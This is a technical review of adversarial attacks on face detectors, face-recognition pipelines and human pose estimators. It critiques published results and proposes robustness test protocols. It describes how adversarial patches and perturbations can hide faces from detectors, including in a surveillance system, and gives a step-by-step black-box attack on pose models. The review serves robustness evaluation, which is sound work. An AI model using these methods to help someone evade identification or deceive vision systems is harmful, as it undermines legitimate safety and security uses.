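A face detector has only two classes, "face" and "background", so the attacker has to change the detector's confidence or the position of its boxes. Okano, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling*, argue that having only these two classes makes attacks harder, because a face has little in common with background. They studied patches placed away from the face. Perturbations that cover the face itself have not had this difficulty.

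Some detectors can find faces as small as 6 by 6 pixels, according to Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019) in *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*. Their baseline detector, SLN, places square anchor boxes with sides of 16, 32, 64 and 128 pixels at every fourth pixel in each direction, which makes 200,000 boxes on a photograph of 1,000 by 800 pixels. A face 45 pixels wide can have an intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.5 with both a 32-pixel and a 64-pixel box, so an attack that suppresses only one size may leave the other able to detect the face. Small faces also leave little room for a patch, since a square patch half as wide as a 6-pixel face has only nine pixels.

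### Detectors built as a cascade

MTCNN, a widely used detector from 2016, runs three networks on a series of shrinking copies of the image, each 0.709 times the size of the one before. The first network, P-Net, proposes face boxes by examining 12-by-12-pixel windows in every copy, so it finds a 120-pixel face in a copy about a tenth of the original size. Non-maximum suppression removes overlapping proposals, R-Net checks the rest, and O-Net refines the boxes again and locates five facial landmarks. Common score thresholds for the three networks are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7.

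A face that P-Net rejects never reaches R-Net or O-Net. An attacker therefore needs to fool only one of the three networks to hide a face, but must fool all three to make the detector report a face that isn't there. Fooling P-Net still requires lowering the score of every window that could propose the face, in every resized copy of the image.

In *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system* (2019), Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues said they knew of no earlier attack on MTCNN and suggested that its cascade of networks probably makes it robust. The thresholds and cropping between the networks do interrupt the gradient, which makes attacks awkward to compute, but an attacker can avoid this problem by attacking only the first network, P-Net. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues did this by finding the resized copy of the image that contributed most to the detection and lowering P-Net's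 face score on that copy and two of similar size.

The researchers optimized the patches on photographs with different head positions and lighting so that they would still work under such changes on camera. They then printed the patches in black and white and filmed people at several distances, with the patches either on a surgical mask or on each cheek. Across 1,000 video frames per setting, the face detector MTCNN missed the face much more often with either arrangement. The patches didn't work well on people who weren't in the training photographs, so the test demonstrates a threat from someone who prepares a patch for their own face. A mask also covers the nose and mouth, which could itself hinder detection, so a repeat of the test would need footage of the same mask without the pattern as a control.

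### Perturbations over the whole image

Bose and Aarabi (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization*, trained a second network, a generator, to produce a perturbation for any face image it receives. The target was a Faster R-CNN face detector with a VGG-16 backbone. Training the generator requires the detector's gradients, but afterwards each new image needs only one pass through the generator. The generator's loss is

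$$L_G=\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(Z_i^{\text{face}}-Z_i^{\text{background}},\,0\right)$$

The first term keeps the attacked image x′ close to the original x. In the second, Z is the detector's raw score for proposal i, so a proposal adds to the loss only while "face" beats "background". The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would reward the generator for detected faces, but its text makes the intention clear.)

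On 600 cropped photographs from the 300-W dataset, the attack reduced the number of detected faces from 597 to 3 at a detection threshold of 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the count only to 8, so the result doesn't depend on a convenient threshold. Compressing the attacked images as JPEGs at a typical quality of 75% raised the share of detected faces from 0.5% to only 5%. The test was easy for the attacker, though, because each image had one prominent face and there was no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation.

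Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) attacked four detectors directly in *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight*. They wanted to stop people from collecting faces for deepfakes, so their attack both hides real faces and adds false ones. It takes up to 200 gradient steps and runs the detector again after each one to find new proposals. Their score is the number of correct detections minus the number of false ones, divided by the number of real faces. The table gives the scores on 909 images from WIDER FACE, a large face detection dataset. Each row shows one perturbation applied to all four detectors.

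| Perturbation computed on | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | PyramidBox, ResNet-50 | S3FD, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | −4.98 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 0.66 | −7.98 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| PyramidBox, ResNet-50 | 0.71 | 0.74 | −19.18 | 0.78 |
| S3FD, VGG-16 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −9.40 |

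An attack that hides every face and creates no false ones scores 0, so the large negative scores come from false faces. This makes the comparison with Bose and Aarabi's method unfair, because that method was designed only to hide faces. It scored 0.17 on the first detector when Li, Yang and colleagues rebuilt it. A score near 0 is also ambiguous, because it can also mean that the detector found every real face and an equal number of false ones.

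A perturbation computed on S3FD lowered the score of the VGG-16 version of Faster R-CNN from 0.81 to 0.02, although the paper concludes that a perturbation for one detector barely affects the others. That conclusion does hold for the two perturbations computed on ResNet detectors. S3FD and the VGG-16 Faster R-CNN share a backbone design, which may partly explain the transfer, but PyramidBox has a different backbone and its score also fell a long way. Keeping the choice of detector secret is weak protection, because a single perturbation computed on all four detectors together lowered the scores of three unseen detectors from about 0.9 to between −0.26 and −1.72.

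A follow-up with the same main title, by Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), attacks the backbone's features instead of the face scores, because most face detectors use one of a few backbone designs. The attack estimates which parts of the features matter most and weakens them. It doesn't require knowing how a particular detector's head works, which should help the perturbation work on other detectors. Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on five detectors. They say researchers have studied face detectors less than classifiers.

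### Patches that come to look like faces

Yang and colleagues looked for a single patch that would hide any face. They pasted it digitally onto the upper part of each face in WIDER FACE, at half the face's width, so it covered a quarter of the face's box. Training lowered the scores of all anchors whose IoU with the real face was above 0.6.

The patch came to look like a face, even when training started from a picture of a lemon or a parachute. Detectors also identified it as a face. The table gives results for SLN on the easiest part of the dataset, at a score threshold of 0.99.

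| Patch on each face | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 73.4% |
| Random noise | 99.1% | 54.9% |
| Ordinary photograph of a face (three tested) | 51.8% to 98.4% | 30.2% to 39.5% |
| Trained to hide the real face | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Trained to hide the real face and itself | 98.2% | 20.6% |

The random noise is an important control, because covering part of a face lowers recall by 18 points even without an attack. The low precision in the fourth row means that almost all of SLN's detections were false, so someone trying to leave no sign of a face in the picture would have failed. The last row is for a version that also lowers the scores of boxes around the patch. It hides fewer real faces but adds almost no false ones.

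The way SLN learns may explain the resemblance. During training, it treats a box as background if the box's IoU with a face is below 0.4. A face-like patch has an IoU of only 0.25 with the box of the real face around it, so the patch may make that box look like a bad fit for a smaller face. Photographs of faces lower recall much more than noise does, which fits this explanation. But Yang and colleagues didn't test the explanation, and they consider the drop from the photographs insignificant.

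These results overstate the danger to systems with lower thresholds. At a threshold of 0.99, lowering a face's score from 0.995 to 0.98 counts as hiding it, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 would still report the face. The effect also depends heavily on the patch's size. Shrinking the patch to 60% of its original size raised recall under the last attack in the table to 62.5%. Even without a patch, SLN finds only 22.5% of all the faces in the validation set at the 0.99 threshold, so the experiment provides little evidence about small faces.

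Patches trained on other detectors also worked on SLN. A patch trained on Faster R-CNN reduced SLN's recall to 3.8%, while patches trained on SSD and RetinaNet reduced it to about 29%. But this Faster R-CNN used SLN as its proposal stage, so its result does not show how well the patch works on an unfamiliar detector.

### Patches in the background

Okano and colleagues placed their patch behind the person instead of on the face. They tiled it across the whole background and, during training, scaled it to the size of the face. They designed the loss to raise the scores of boxes that only partly overlap the face, with an IoU between 0.3 and 0.6, so that the detector reports a badly placed box instead of a good one.

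Two patches were trained for each detector, one on CASIA Gait B, which has many small faces, and one on FaceForensics++, in which most faces are large. The table shows the share of faces each detector still found.

| Detector | Small faces, patch trained on small | Small faces, patch trained on large | Large faces, patch trained on small | Large faces, patch trained on large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
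| MTCNN | 17.1% | 17.1% | 94.6% | 94.5% |
| S3FD | 65.6% | 66.4% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| RetinaFace | 64.9% | 65.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% |

The attack does much more damage to small faces than to large ones. Okano and colleagues take the similar results for the two training sets as a sign that the patches generalize. But the training may have contributed little, and any busy background might have had much the same effect. They acknowledge that the loss was often zero early in training, which provided no signal for improving the patch. Replacing the background with an ordinary pattern would show which explanation is correct.

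The MTCNN result needs a second control. S3FD's detections on the clean images appear to serve as the correct answers for all three detectors. If so, any small face that MTCNN would have missed anyway counts as a success for the attack.

### Detecting a face and recognizing it

Face recognition systems run a detector and then a separate network, the recognizer. The surveillance system *City Sentinel* (2026) is a typical current example. Its detector, RetinaFace, finds and aligns each face, and its recognizer, ArcFace, turns the face into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. The system reports a match if the cosine similarity between this embedding and that of an enrolled person exceeds 0.35.

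An attack on the recognizer can leave the detector working almost normally. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, attacked ArcFace on 3,000 photographs and then ran MTCNN on the attacked images. The detector's boxes had an average IoU of 0.93 to 0.94 with those on the clean images. Even this small shift weakened the attacks. For the strongest one, LowKey, the similarity between the clean and attacked versions of a photograph rose from −0.58 to −0.30. That is still far too low for a match, but the shift in the boxes could make a weaker attack fail.

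The choice of detector matters more, because detectors crop faces differently. LowKey succeeded on every photograph when it used the same detector as the system. Its success rate was 22% when it based its perturbations on crops from the CenterFace detector and the system used OpenCV's detector. Attackers can reduce this problem by varying the crops during the attack. With another pair of detectors, this raised LowKey's success rate from 66% to 90%.

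In *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023) attacked MTCNN and a recognizer together. They added patterned glasses frames to the photographs and ran PGD on a weighted sum of two losses, one for MTCNN's P-Net and one for the recognizer. Attacks on only one component always fooled that component but fooled the other less than half the time.

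The joint attack can keep a face detectable, which an impostor needs. Large frames with an unoptimized pattern lowered P-Net's average score from 0.78 or more to 0.55 or less, below its usual threshold. After optimization, the score was at least 0.85 and the recognizer accepted the wearer as someone else. Thin frames designed for the opposite goal hid the face from both components. The experiment used only five people, with five images each, and the attacker had full access to the system.

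Whether an attack succeeds on the whole system depends on what the attacker wants:

| Attacker's goal | Detector | Recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| Pass as someone else | Must find the face | Must match the chosen person |
| Stay anonymous where a missing face sets off an alarm | Must find the face | Must not match the true person |
| Stay anonymous where there is no such alarm | May miss the face | Must not match if the detector finds the face |

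Singh and colleagues count an attack as an overall success only if it achieves its goal against both components. That standard is too strict for the last row, because any of their attacks on a single component would have been enough to stay anonymous on a camera without an alarm. Under their standard, those attacks had an overall success rate below 50%.

An evaluator can't work out an attack's overall success rate from separate tests of the detector and the recognizer. Suppose the detector finds the face in 60% of an impostor's attacked images, and the recognizer accepts 80% of the images when the faces are cropped by hand. The impostor could get through with anything from 40% to 60% of the images, depending on how many are in both groups, and the result could also change because the detector may crop faces differently. The evaluator should therefore run the complete system on each attacked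 image and record whether it found the face, where it put the box and whom it matched.

Some systems also include a filter meant to spot attacked images. According to *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026), many such filters were designed for object recognition and often miss attacks on face verification. The complete test should include an attacker who knows about the filter.

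### Where the evidence is thin

Most of the direct attacks on face detectors date from 2018 and 2019, and several used only one detector. Face recognizers have had more systematic tests; *RobFR* (2020), for example, compared many of them under both white-box and black-box attacks. The newest study here, by Croft and colleagues, covers seven detectors but doesn't include attacks meant to make them miss a face. Okano and colleagues tested RetinaFace, which is still in use, but only with patches in the background, so their result doesn't show how well it withstands a white-box attack on the face itself.

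A stronger test could use the attacks that Li, Chen and Hu ran on object detectors, which raise the class loss, the box loss or both. They tried four PGD step sizes, and a quarter of the perturbation budget did the most damage. The same attacks would work on a face detector trained with a face score and a box loss. The tester should run enough steps for recall to settle, and report recall separately for small and large faces.

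Landmarks need a separate test, because an attack that moves the predicted eye positions could disrupt recognition while the bounding box stays in place. Croft and colleagues left alignment out of their experiments, and Singh and colleagues attacked only P-Net's face score, so neither study measured this risk.

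## Testing a pose estimator

A pose estimator outputs points, like the landmarks from a face detector. How easily an attacker can move a point depends on how the network represents positions and, in a picture of several people, on how the system assigns joints to people.

### Coordinates and heatmaps

A regression model outputs each joint's x and y coordinates directly. DeepPose (2014) is the classic example. A heatmap model outputs a map for each joint and places the joint at the map's peak. It is trained to match a map with a smooth bump centred on the joint's true position. Lan and colleagues report that heatmaps made pose estimation much more accurate and are now the usual choice.

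In a regression model, every change to the final features shifts the coordinates a little, and an attack can build up these shifts step by step. In a heatmap model, the prediction doesn't move until another cell's value exceeds the peak's. Suppose the left-wrist heatmap has a value of 0.9 at the left wrist and 0.4 at the right one. If an attack changes these to 0.7 and 0.6, the output stays the same. A slightly larger change moves the predicted wrist to the other arm.

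Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness for Pose Estimation via Stable Heatmap Regression*, give two reasons why heatmap predictions can be unstable. First, the map for a difficult image may have several peaks of similar height, so a slight change in the image can make a different one the highest. Second, the smooth bump around a peak gives the neighboring cells nearly the same value as the peak. An attacker gains little from the second, because a jump to the next cell is usually too short to count as an error under PCKh. Zhang and colleagues studied hand poses under natural disturbances such as blur, but an attacker could also exploit peaks of similar height that are far apart.

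### One person or several

A top-down system runs a person detector, crops the image around each person and estimates the joints in each crop. A bottom-up system finds all the joints in the image at once, then groups them into people. Its map for noses should therefore have one peak per visible nose. HigherHRNet, a common bottom-up model, gives each joint a learned tag and groups joints with similar tags. According to Lan and colleagues, top-down systems tend to be more accurate, but they take longer when there are more people, while bottom-up systems take roughly the same time.

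In a top-down system, an attacker can hide a person from the detector, shift the box so that it excludes a foot, or move the predicted joints inside an unchanged box. In a bottom-up system, the attacker can create false peaks or change the tags, which could attach one person's arm to another person's body. Single-stage models such as YOLO-Pose predict people and their joints together, so they have no separate detector to attack.

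### One step, ten steps and a hundred

*On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (Shah, Jain and colleagues, 2019) attacked both regression and heatmap models. Its main experiments used MPII, a dataset of people in everyday activities, and measured the share of each model's clean PCKh that remained under attack.

Several of the models stack hourglass networks, which shrink the feature maps and then enlarge them again. Each hourglass refines the heatmaps from the one before. DLCM uses five hourglasses and also learns to represent bones and larger body parts. The table shows the results of ten steps of IGSM, a close variant of PGD, at a perturbation budget of 8.

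| Model | Output | Share of clean PCKh kept |
|---|---|---|
| DLCM | Heatmaps | 21.6% |
| Hourglass, eight stacks | Heatmaps | 18.5% |
| ResNet without pre-training | Heatmaps | 17.3% |
| Hourglass, two stacks | Heatmaps | 15.6% |
| DeepPose, rebuilt with a ResNet | Coordinates | 6.8% |

FGSM, which takes a single step, does far less damage than attacks with more steps. The least affected model kept about 75% of its score under FGSM, compared with about 20% after ten steps. Shah and colleagues identify that model as the two-stack hourglass with all its stacks under attack, although by the figures in the table it should be DLCM. After 100 steps at the same budget, every model kept less than 5%. A tester who used only FGSM would wrongly conclude that these models are fairly robust.

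Targeted attacks need more steps than untargeted ones. Shah and colleagues took the target pose from another image and made sure that it put every joint too far from its true position to count as correct. The best step size was between a ninth and a seventh of the perturbation budget, compared with a third to a half for untargeted attacks. After 100 steps, about 90% of the predicted joints were within half a head length of the target, so an attacker with access to the weights can choose almost the whole pose.

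Attacking the intermediate heatmaps also helps. Using the losses of all the stacks instead of just the last raised the share of joints that reached their targets from 66.3% to 80.5% with two stacks and from 60.5% to 73.0% with eight. Errors in an early stack carry over into the later ones, and the extra losses give the attacker a stronger gradient.

### Why heatmaps seem more robust

The two ResNet models in the table give the fairest comparison between predicting heatmaps and regressing coordinates, because they have the same kind of backbone. The heatmap model kept 17.3% of its score and the regression model kept 6.8%, even though only the regression model's backbone started from ImageNet weights. A pre-trained version of the heatmap model was more robust, nearly matching DLCM, so the gap between two pre-trained models would be wider.

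Shah and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, a heatmap can only place a joint inside the image, while a regression model can output impossible coordinates. Second, the regression loss measures the distance between the predicted and true positions, so raising it lowers PCKh almost directly, while the heatmap loss is less closely tied to the score.

If the second explanation is right, the heatmap models' advantage comes partly from a poor choice of loss for the attack, and a different loss could make them look weaker without any change to the models. Cisse and colleagues' work on an hourglass network supports this. Their Houdini loss was much more effective than the training loss in untargeted attacks, and on one example image it reduced PCKh from 81.25% to zero in 55 steps. The heatmap models' lead after ten steps is therefore real for the attack used to measure it, but may shrink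 under one that suits heatmaps better.

Shah and colleagues compared the bumps in predicted heatmaps with ideal ones. The predicted bumps were almost as regular under attack as on clean images. Targeted attacks often left two well-formed bumps, one at the true joint and one at the attacker's target. A filter that looks for distorted heatmaps would therefore miss most errors caused by the attacks.

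### Which joints fail

Attack results vary widely between joints, which the average over all joints doesn't show. This table averages results over six models under iterative attacks. It shows the share of each joint's clean score that remained after untargeted attacks, and the share of joints that reached the attacker's chosen position after targeted attacks.

| Joint | Score kept, untargeted | Target reached, targeted |
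|---|---|---|
| Neck | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Head | 23.6% | 52.0% |
| Shoulder | 20.0% | 68.9% |
| Elbow | 12.8% | 62.1% |
| Wrist | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| Knee | 5.5% | 63.6% |
| Ankle | 4.8% | 56.0% |
| Hip | 3.1% | 82.0% |

Untargeted attacks are least effective on necks and most effective on hips, knees and ankles. Shah and colleagues think this is because the head is in much the same place in every training crop, while limbs can be almost anywhere. A network that has learned where heads usually are is hard to push into predicting a different position.

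For targeted attacks, hips are again the easiest joints to move, but necks now come second and wrists last. This is likely because necks have less far to move. If the neck is in a similar place in most crops, its target position is probably close to its real one, whereas a wrist may have to cross the image. A joint that resists random displacement can therefore still be easy to move to a chosen place nearby.

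The per-joint results also raise doubts about the ranking of the models. DLCM has the best overall score in the earlier table, but the eight-stack hourglass kept more of its score on every joint except the neck, where the two were almost equal. Shah and colleagues attribute DLCM's robustness to its use of skeletal structure, but its uncertain lead only weakly supports that explanation.

### One perturbation for many images

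Shah and colleagues made a universal perturbation by going through the training images in batches of 16. For each batch, they added a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign while keeping the total within the budget. At a budget of 16, the perturbation left the models with an average of 9.9% of their PCKh on new images. Attacks computed separately for each image left about 8%, so a single perturbation prepared in advance was nearly as effective. A perturbation made from 2,500 training images instead of 25,925 left the models with 18%.

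When enlarged, the perturbations for heatmap models show limbs, heads and shoulders scattered over the whole image. The models often predicted the same wrong pose for different photographs, one that resembled a figure visible in the perturbation. The perturbation for DeepPose has no such shapes. This fits the difference in design, since a heatmap model searches the image for things that look like joints, and the perturbation contains such shapes.

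Perturbations computed for one image lost most of their effect when mirrored. They usually left a model with 5% to 10% of its score, but with 70% to 75% when Shah and colleagues flipped them before adding them. Universal perturbations did as much damage flipped as unflipped. The researchers didn't test whether flipping or smoothing the input, which takes little computation, would defend against an attacker who expects it.

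Universal perturbations also worked to some extent on other pose models. One computed for the eight-stack hourglass reduced three other hourglass-based models to 42–52% of their original scores, and two models of other designs to 74% and 78%. Across all pairs of models, the average loss was about a third, which is too small to support Shah and colleagues' claim that such attacks make pose estimators useless.

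The changes are also often visible at a budget of 16. The researchers estimated that a viewer would notice them 17% of the time at a budget of 4, 48% at 8 and 78% at 16, based on a study in which 36 people compared original and attacked images.

### Inventing people

For scenes with several people, Shah and colleagues compared HigherHRNet, a bottom-up model, with a top-down system that pairs HRNet, a related network, with a Faster R-CNN person detector. They used 1,000 images from COCO, on which HigherHRNet had an AP of 63.0% and the top-down system 70.5% before any attack. The attacks ran for ten steps.

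| Budget | Bottom-up, AP kept | Top-down, AP kept | Bottom-up, people per image | Top-down, people per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 7.8% | 52.5% | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.6% | 29.5% | 47 | 11 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 7.0% | 119 | 12 |
| 32 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 209 | 11 |

The images contained 2.3 people on average. At a budget of 8, the bottom-up model detected 119, because the attack filled its heatmaps with well-formed peaks and the model has no limit on how many people it can assemble from them. FGSM at the same budget raised the bottom-up count only to about four. In one picture, both systems detected people on giraffes.

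The two attacks weren't equally thorough, so top-down systems may not be as safe as the table suggests. The bottom-up attack raised the losses for both heatmaps and tags. The top-down attack targeted only the person detector, and the joint estimator then ran on the resulting image. Shah and colleagues left an attack on both stages for later because cropping and resizing interrupt the gradient. The top-down figures are therefore upper limits on the performance that system would keep if both stages were attacked.

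Once the box is fixed, resizing only computes weighted averages of neighbouring pixels, so gradients can pass through it. Only the choice of box is discontinuous. An attacker can work around this by keeping the boxes constant for one gradient step, running the detector again, and repeating.

Testing on ordinary image corruption does not reveal this weakness, and a system that passes such a test may still keep less than 1% of its AP under attack. *When Human Pose Estimation Meets Robustness* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2021) applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital effects at five strengths. A ResNet-50 top-down model kept 68% of its AP on average, and top-down and bottom-up models degraded in similar ways. Models with larger backbones were more robust.

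Estimators that predict positions in three dimensions can fail just as badly. Shah and colleagues attacked one through the part that estimates depth, which regresses its output directly. Ten attack steps at a budget of 8 raised the average joint error from 60 to 360 millimetres, about the same as an untrained network's.

### The comparison with segmentation

Shah and colleagues conclude that pose estimation is more robust than semantic segmentation. They report that under FGSM, pose estimators lose about 30% of their PCKh and segmentation models lose about 80% of their IoU. They took the segmentation figure from the early study by Arnab and colleagues, so the two numbers were measured on different networks and images, with different metrics.

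The 80% is also close to the worst case. At a budget of 8 on PASCAL VOC, the nine models that Arnab and colleagues tested lost between 47% and 79% of their IoU. The dataset also makes a large difference. At a budget of 32, the segmentation network PSPNet kept 27.9% of its IoU on PASCAL VOC but only 2.5% on Cityscapes. Since results for the same kind of network can vary this much between datasets, a difference between pose on MPII and segmentation on PASCAL VOC can't be attributed to the task alone.

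Shah and colleagues note that PCKh, which ignores displacements shorter than half a head, is the more lenient score, and that this may explain part of the gap.

Adding the ten-step results changes the picture. All figures are for a budget of 8.

| Attack | Pose, PCKh kept | Segmentation, IoU kept |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | About 70% | 21% to 53% |
| Ten steps | 7% to 22% | 10% to 28% |
| 100 steps | Under 5% | Not tested in this study |

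After ten steps, the pose estimators have no advantage left. Segmentation does slightly better, but the difference means little because Arnab and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1 per step and Shah and colleagues by roughly 3 to 4. Still, a large gap in robustness should not vanish between one step and ten.

Shah and colleagues see further evidence in the number of attack steps. They say about ten steps can completely ruin a classifier or segmentation model, whereas pose estimators can need 100. But the rule they cite for the number of steps comes from work on classifiers. When Arnab and colleagues used the number this rule gives on segmentation models, the models still kept 10% to 28% of their IoU. In the later tests of DeepLabV3, 100 steps of PGD reduced its mIoU to only a few per cent, much like the pose estimators' result.

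The 100-step result undermines the claim in another way. All the pose models lost at least 95% of their score within the same budget, so an attacker with the weights can find perturbations that ruin them. Running 100 steps takes about ten times as long as running ten, but that delay doesn't protect the system. The experiments do support the conclusion that FGSM is a particularly poor test of pose estimators.

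Shah and colleagues suspect that hourglass networks gain some robustness from repeatedly shrinking and enlarging their feature maps, as multiscale segmentation models do. Arnab and colleagues' results modestly support this. A multiscale version of DeepLab kept 28% after ten steps, while the single-scale version kept 18%.

### Two tests of the same model

HigherHRNet did far better in another white-box test. In *Local imperceptible adversarial attacks against human pose estimation networks* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues attacked it on COCO with ten steps and a budget of 16. It kept 74% of its AP under BIM and 69% under PGD. In Shah and colleagues' test, it kept only 0.4% with the same nominal budget and number of steps, and even a single FGSM step left it with only 49%.

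The attack used its full budget, since the noise level that Liu and colleagues report corresponds to a typical change of about 16 per colour value. The problem seems to be their step size, which is listed as 16/200, while the limit is 16/255. If both are on the same scale, each step was larger than the whole budget and moved pixel values from one end of the allowed range to the other, so the attack couldn't improve gradually. Shah and colleagues also attacked the tags that group joints into people, while Liu and colleagues' loss covered only the heatmaps.

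The paper mainly proposes an attack that changes few pixels. It repeatedly picks the pixels most useful to the attack, up to 10,000 in a 512 by 512 image, or 3.8%. This lowered HigherHRNet's AP from 67.1% to 60.5%, so the model kept 90% of its score. With 100,000 pixels, the AP was still 53.7%. The listed limit on the change to each pixel was 160, ten times that of the full-image attacks, so these results aren't evidence that small changes to a few pixels would have the same effect.

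### An attack without the weights

*A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition* (Mroczek and Kepski, 2026) attacked pose estimators in video. The attacker sees only the predicted joints, not gradients or confidence scores. The attack measures its progress by computing the object keypoint similarity (OKS) between the poses predicted on the clean and altered frames, so it doesn't need the true pose.

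It works through each frame as follows:

1. Add strong random noise to the frame, which gives a starting point with a low OKS.
2. Create 30 variations of the current noise, all equally strong, and run the estimator on each.
3. Keep the variation with the lowest score. The score gives a weight of 0.9 to the similarity with the current clean pose and 0.1 to the similarity with the previous frame's clean pose.
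4. Adjust the noise slightly and repeat, for 15 rounds in total.
5. Use the result as the starting point for the next frame.

The method allows up to 902 queries per frame. At 30 frames per second, one second of video could take about 27,000 queries, so the attack suits recorded video better than a live camera.

The researchers tested four models on about a third of the test videos from Penn Action, a dataset of sports and exercise clips. A separate network then used the predicted joints to recognize the action. The control was random noise with the same budget and number of queries.

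| Pose model | Type | Fall in mean OKS | Action accuracy, clean | With random noise | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Top-down | 0.132 | 79.0% | 78.1% | 72.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | Top-down | 0.149 | 73.5% | 72.4% | 66.3% |
| YOLO-Pose M | Single-stage | 0.080 | 76.8% | 72.5% | 69.9% |
| YOLO-Pose S | Single-stage | 0.115 | 71.7% | 65.3% | 57.9% |

The attack does more damage than random noise on all four models, but the margin varies. Noise alone accounts for about a sixth of the loss in action accuracy on the two top-down models. On YOLO-Pose M it accounts for more than 60%, so the attack's search adds little there. Without the noise control, the full loss on each model would have been attributed to the attack.

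The damage is also much smaller than in white-box tests. The two top-down models had mean OKS scores of 0.74 and 0.69 before the attack and lost about a fifth of that, although the attack could change each pixel by up to 10. Videos in which the recognized action changed already had a lower OKS before the attack, which suggests that the attack mostly works on videos that were already difficult for the estimator.

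Mroczek and Kepski then separated the two stages of the top-down systems. In one version, the joint estimator received boxes the detector had found on the clean frames, and in another it received the true boxes.

| Pose model | Fall in OKS, detector sees attacked frames | Boxes from clean frames | True boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.132 | 0.054 | 0.041 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.149 | 0.085 | 0.071 |

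Protecting the detector removes 59% of the damage for ResNet-50 and 43% for MobileNetV2. The attack also increased the number of frames per video in which the detector lost the person, from 4.9 to 16.3 for ResNet-50 and from 8.6 to 21.6 for MobileNetV2. Much of the damage to pose estimation therefore comes from attacking the person detector. The search may not account for all of the remaining damage, because random noise lowered the full ResNet-50 system's OKS by 0.044 and the versions with protected boxes were not tested with random noise.

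### A test protocol

The attacker's goal determines how to treat the detector. To make a pedestrian vanish, it's enough to suppress the person's box. To make a pedestrian who is stepping off the kerb appear to stand still, the detector must still find the person and only the joints should move. For a system that has to withstand both, a white-box test could go as follows:

1. **Set up the system as in use.** Shah and colleagues turned off mirroring and multiscale processing, which many systems use to improve accuracy. If the deployed system averages its predictions over an image and its mirror image, the attack should compute gradients through both. Arnab and colleagues found that input transformations help only a little once the attacker takes them into account.
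2. **Attack each stage, then both.** In a top-down system, attack the joint estimator with the boxes from the clean image, then the detector alone, then the two together, updating the boxes as the image changes. In a bottom-up system, attack the heatmaps, the tags and both.
3. **Try more than one loss.** Use the training loss at every intermediate output, and add a loss tied to the score, such as Houdini. For heatmap models, also run targeted attacks towards a distant peak, such as the opposite wrist.
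4. **Increase the steps until the score settles.** Start with ten, go on to 100, and keep doubling. Try several step sizes below the budget at each length, and include random noise of the same strength as a control.
5. **Report each joint separately.** Give the clean and attacked PCKh for each joint, along with the median distance it moved, which separates a wrist that just crosses the limit from one that lands on another person. For scenes with several people, count the missing and invented people before any score threshold and again at the one the system uses.

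## Comparing tasks fairly and explaining the gap

Shah and colleagues claimed that pose estimation is more robust than segmentation, but they used different networks, images and scores for the two tasks. Some tasks could still be inherently harder to attack. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) argues mathematically that a model with many outputs resists attack because a change that spoils one output may leave another unchanged or even improve it. The paper treats each pixel of a segmentation map as a separate task, and offers this argument to explain early reports that segmentation models were more robust than classifiers.

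### Why gradients cancel

Suppose a model has M outputs, each with its own loss, and the attacker raises the average of these losses. If r_c is the gradient of output c's loss with respect to the image, the gradient of the average is

$$R=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{c=1}^{M} r_c$$

Mao and colleagues define vulnerability as the largest change in loss that a perturbation within the budget can cause, averaged over images. For a very small budget, the loss is almost linear in the image, so this change is the budget multiplied by the length of R. (That is the rule for an L2 budget, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes to all colour values.) The argument therefore turns on how long R is compared with the gradient of a single output. Squaring R and averaging over images gives

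$$\mathbb{E}\|R\|^2=\frac{1}{M^2}\left(\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}\|r_i\|^2+2\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{E}[r_i\cdot r_j]\right)$$

If every gradient has the same average squared length, σ², the first sum is Mσ². If the outputs are also independent, their gradients point in similar directions as often as in opposing ones, so the dot products in the second sum average to zero. The average squared length of R is therefore σ²/M, and its typical length is σ/√M.

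Real outputs are related, above all neighbouring pixels. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, so that its average dot product is ρσ², the M(M − 1)/2 pairs add M(M − 1)ρσ² to the bracket, and the typical length becomes

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|R\|^2}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

Mao and colleagues' theorem allows a different covariance for each pair and reduces to this formula when all pairs have the same covariance. The table gives the length of R as a fraction of the length of a single output's gradient.

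| Outputs attacked together | Independent | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 800,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

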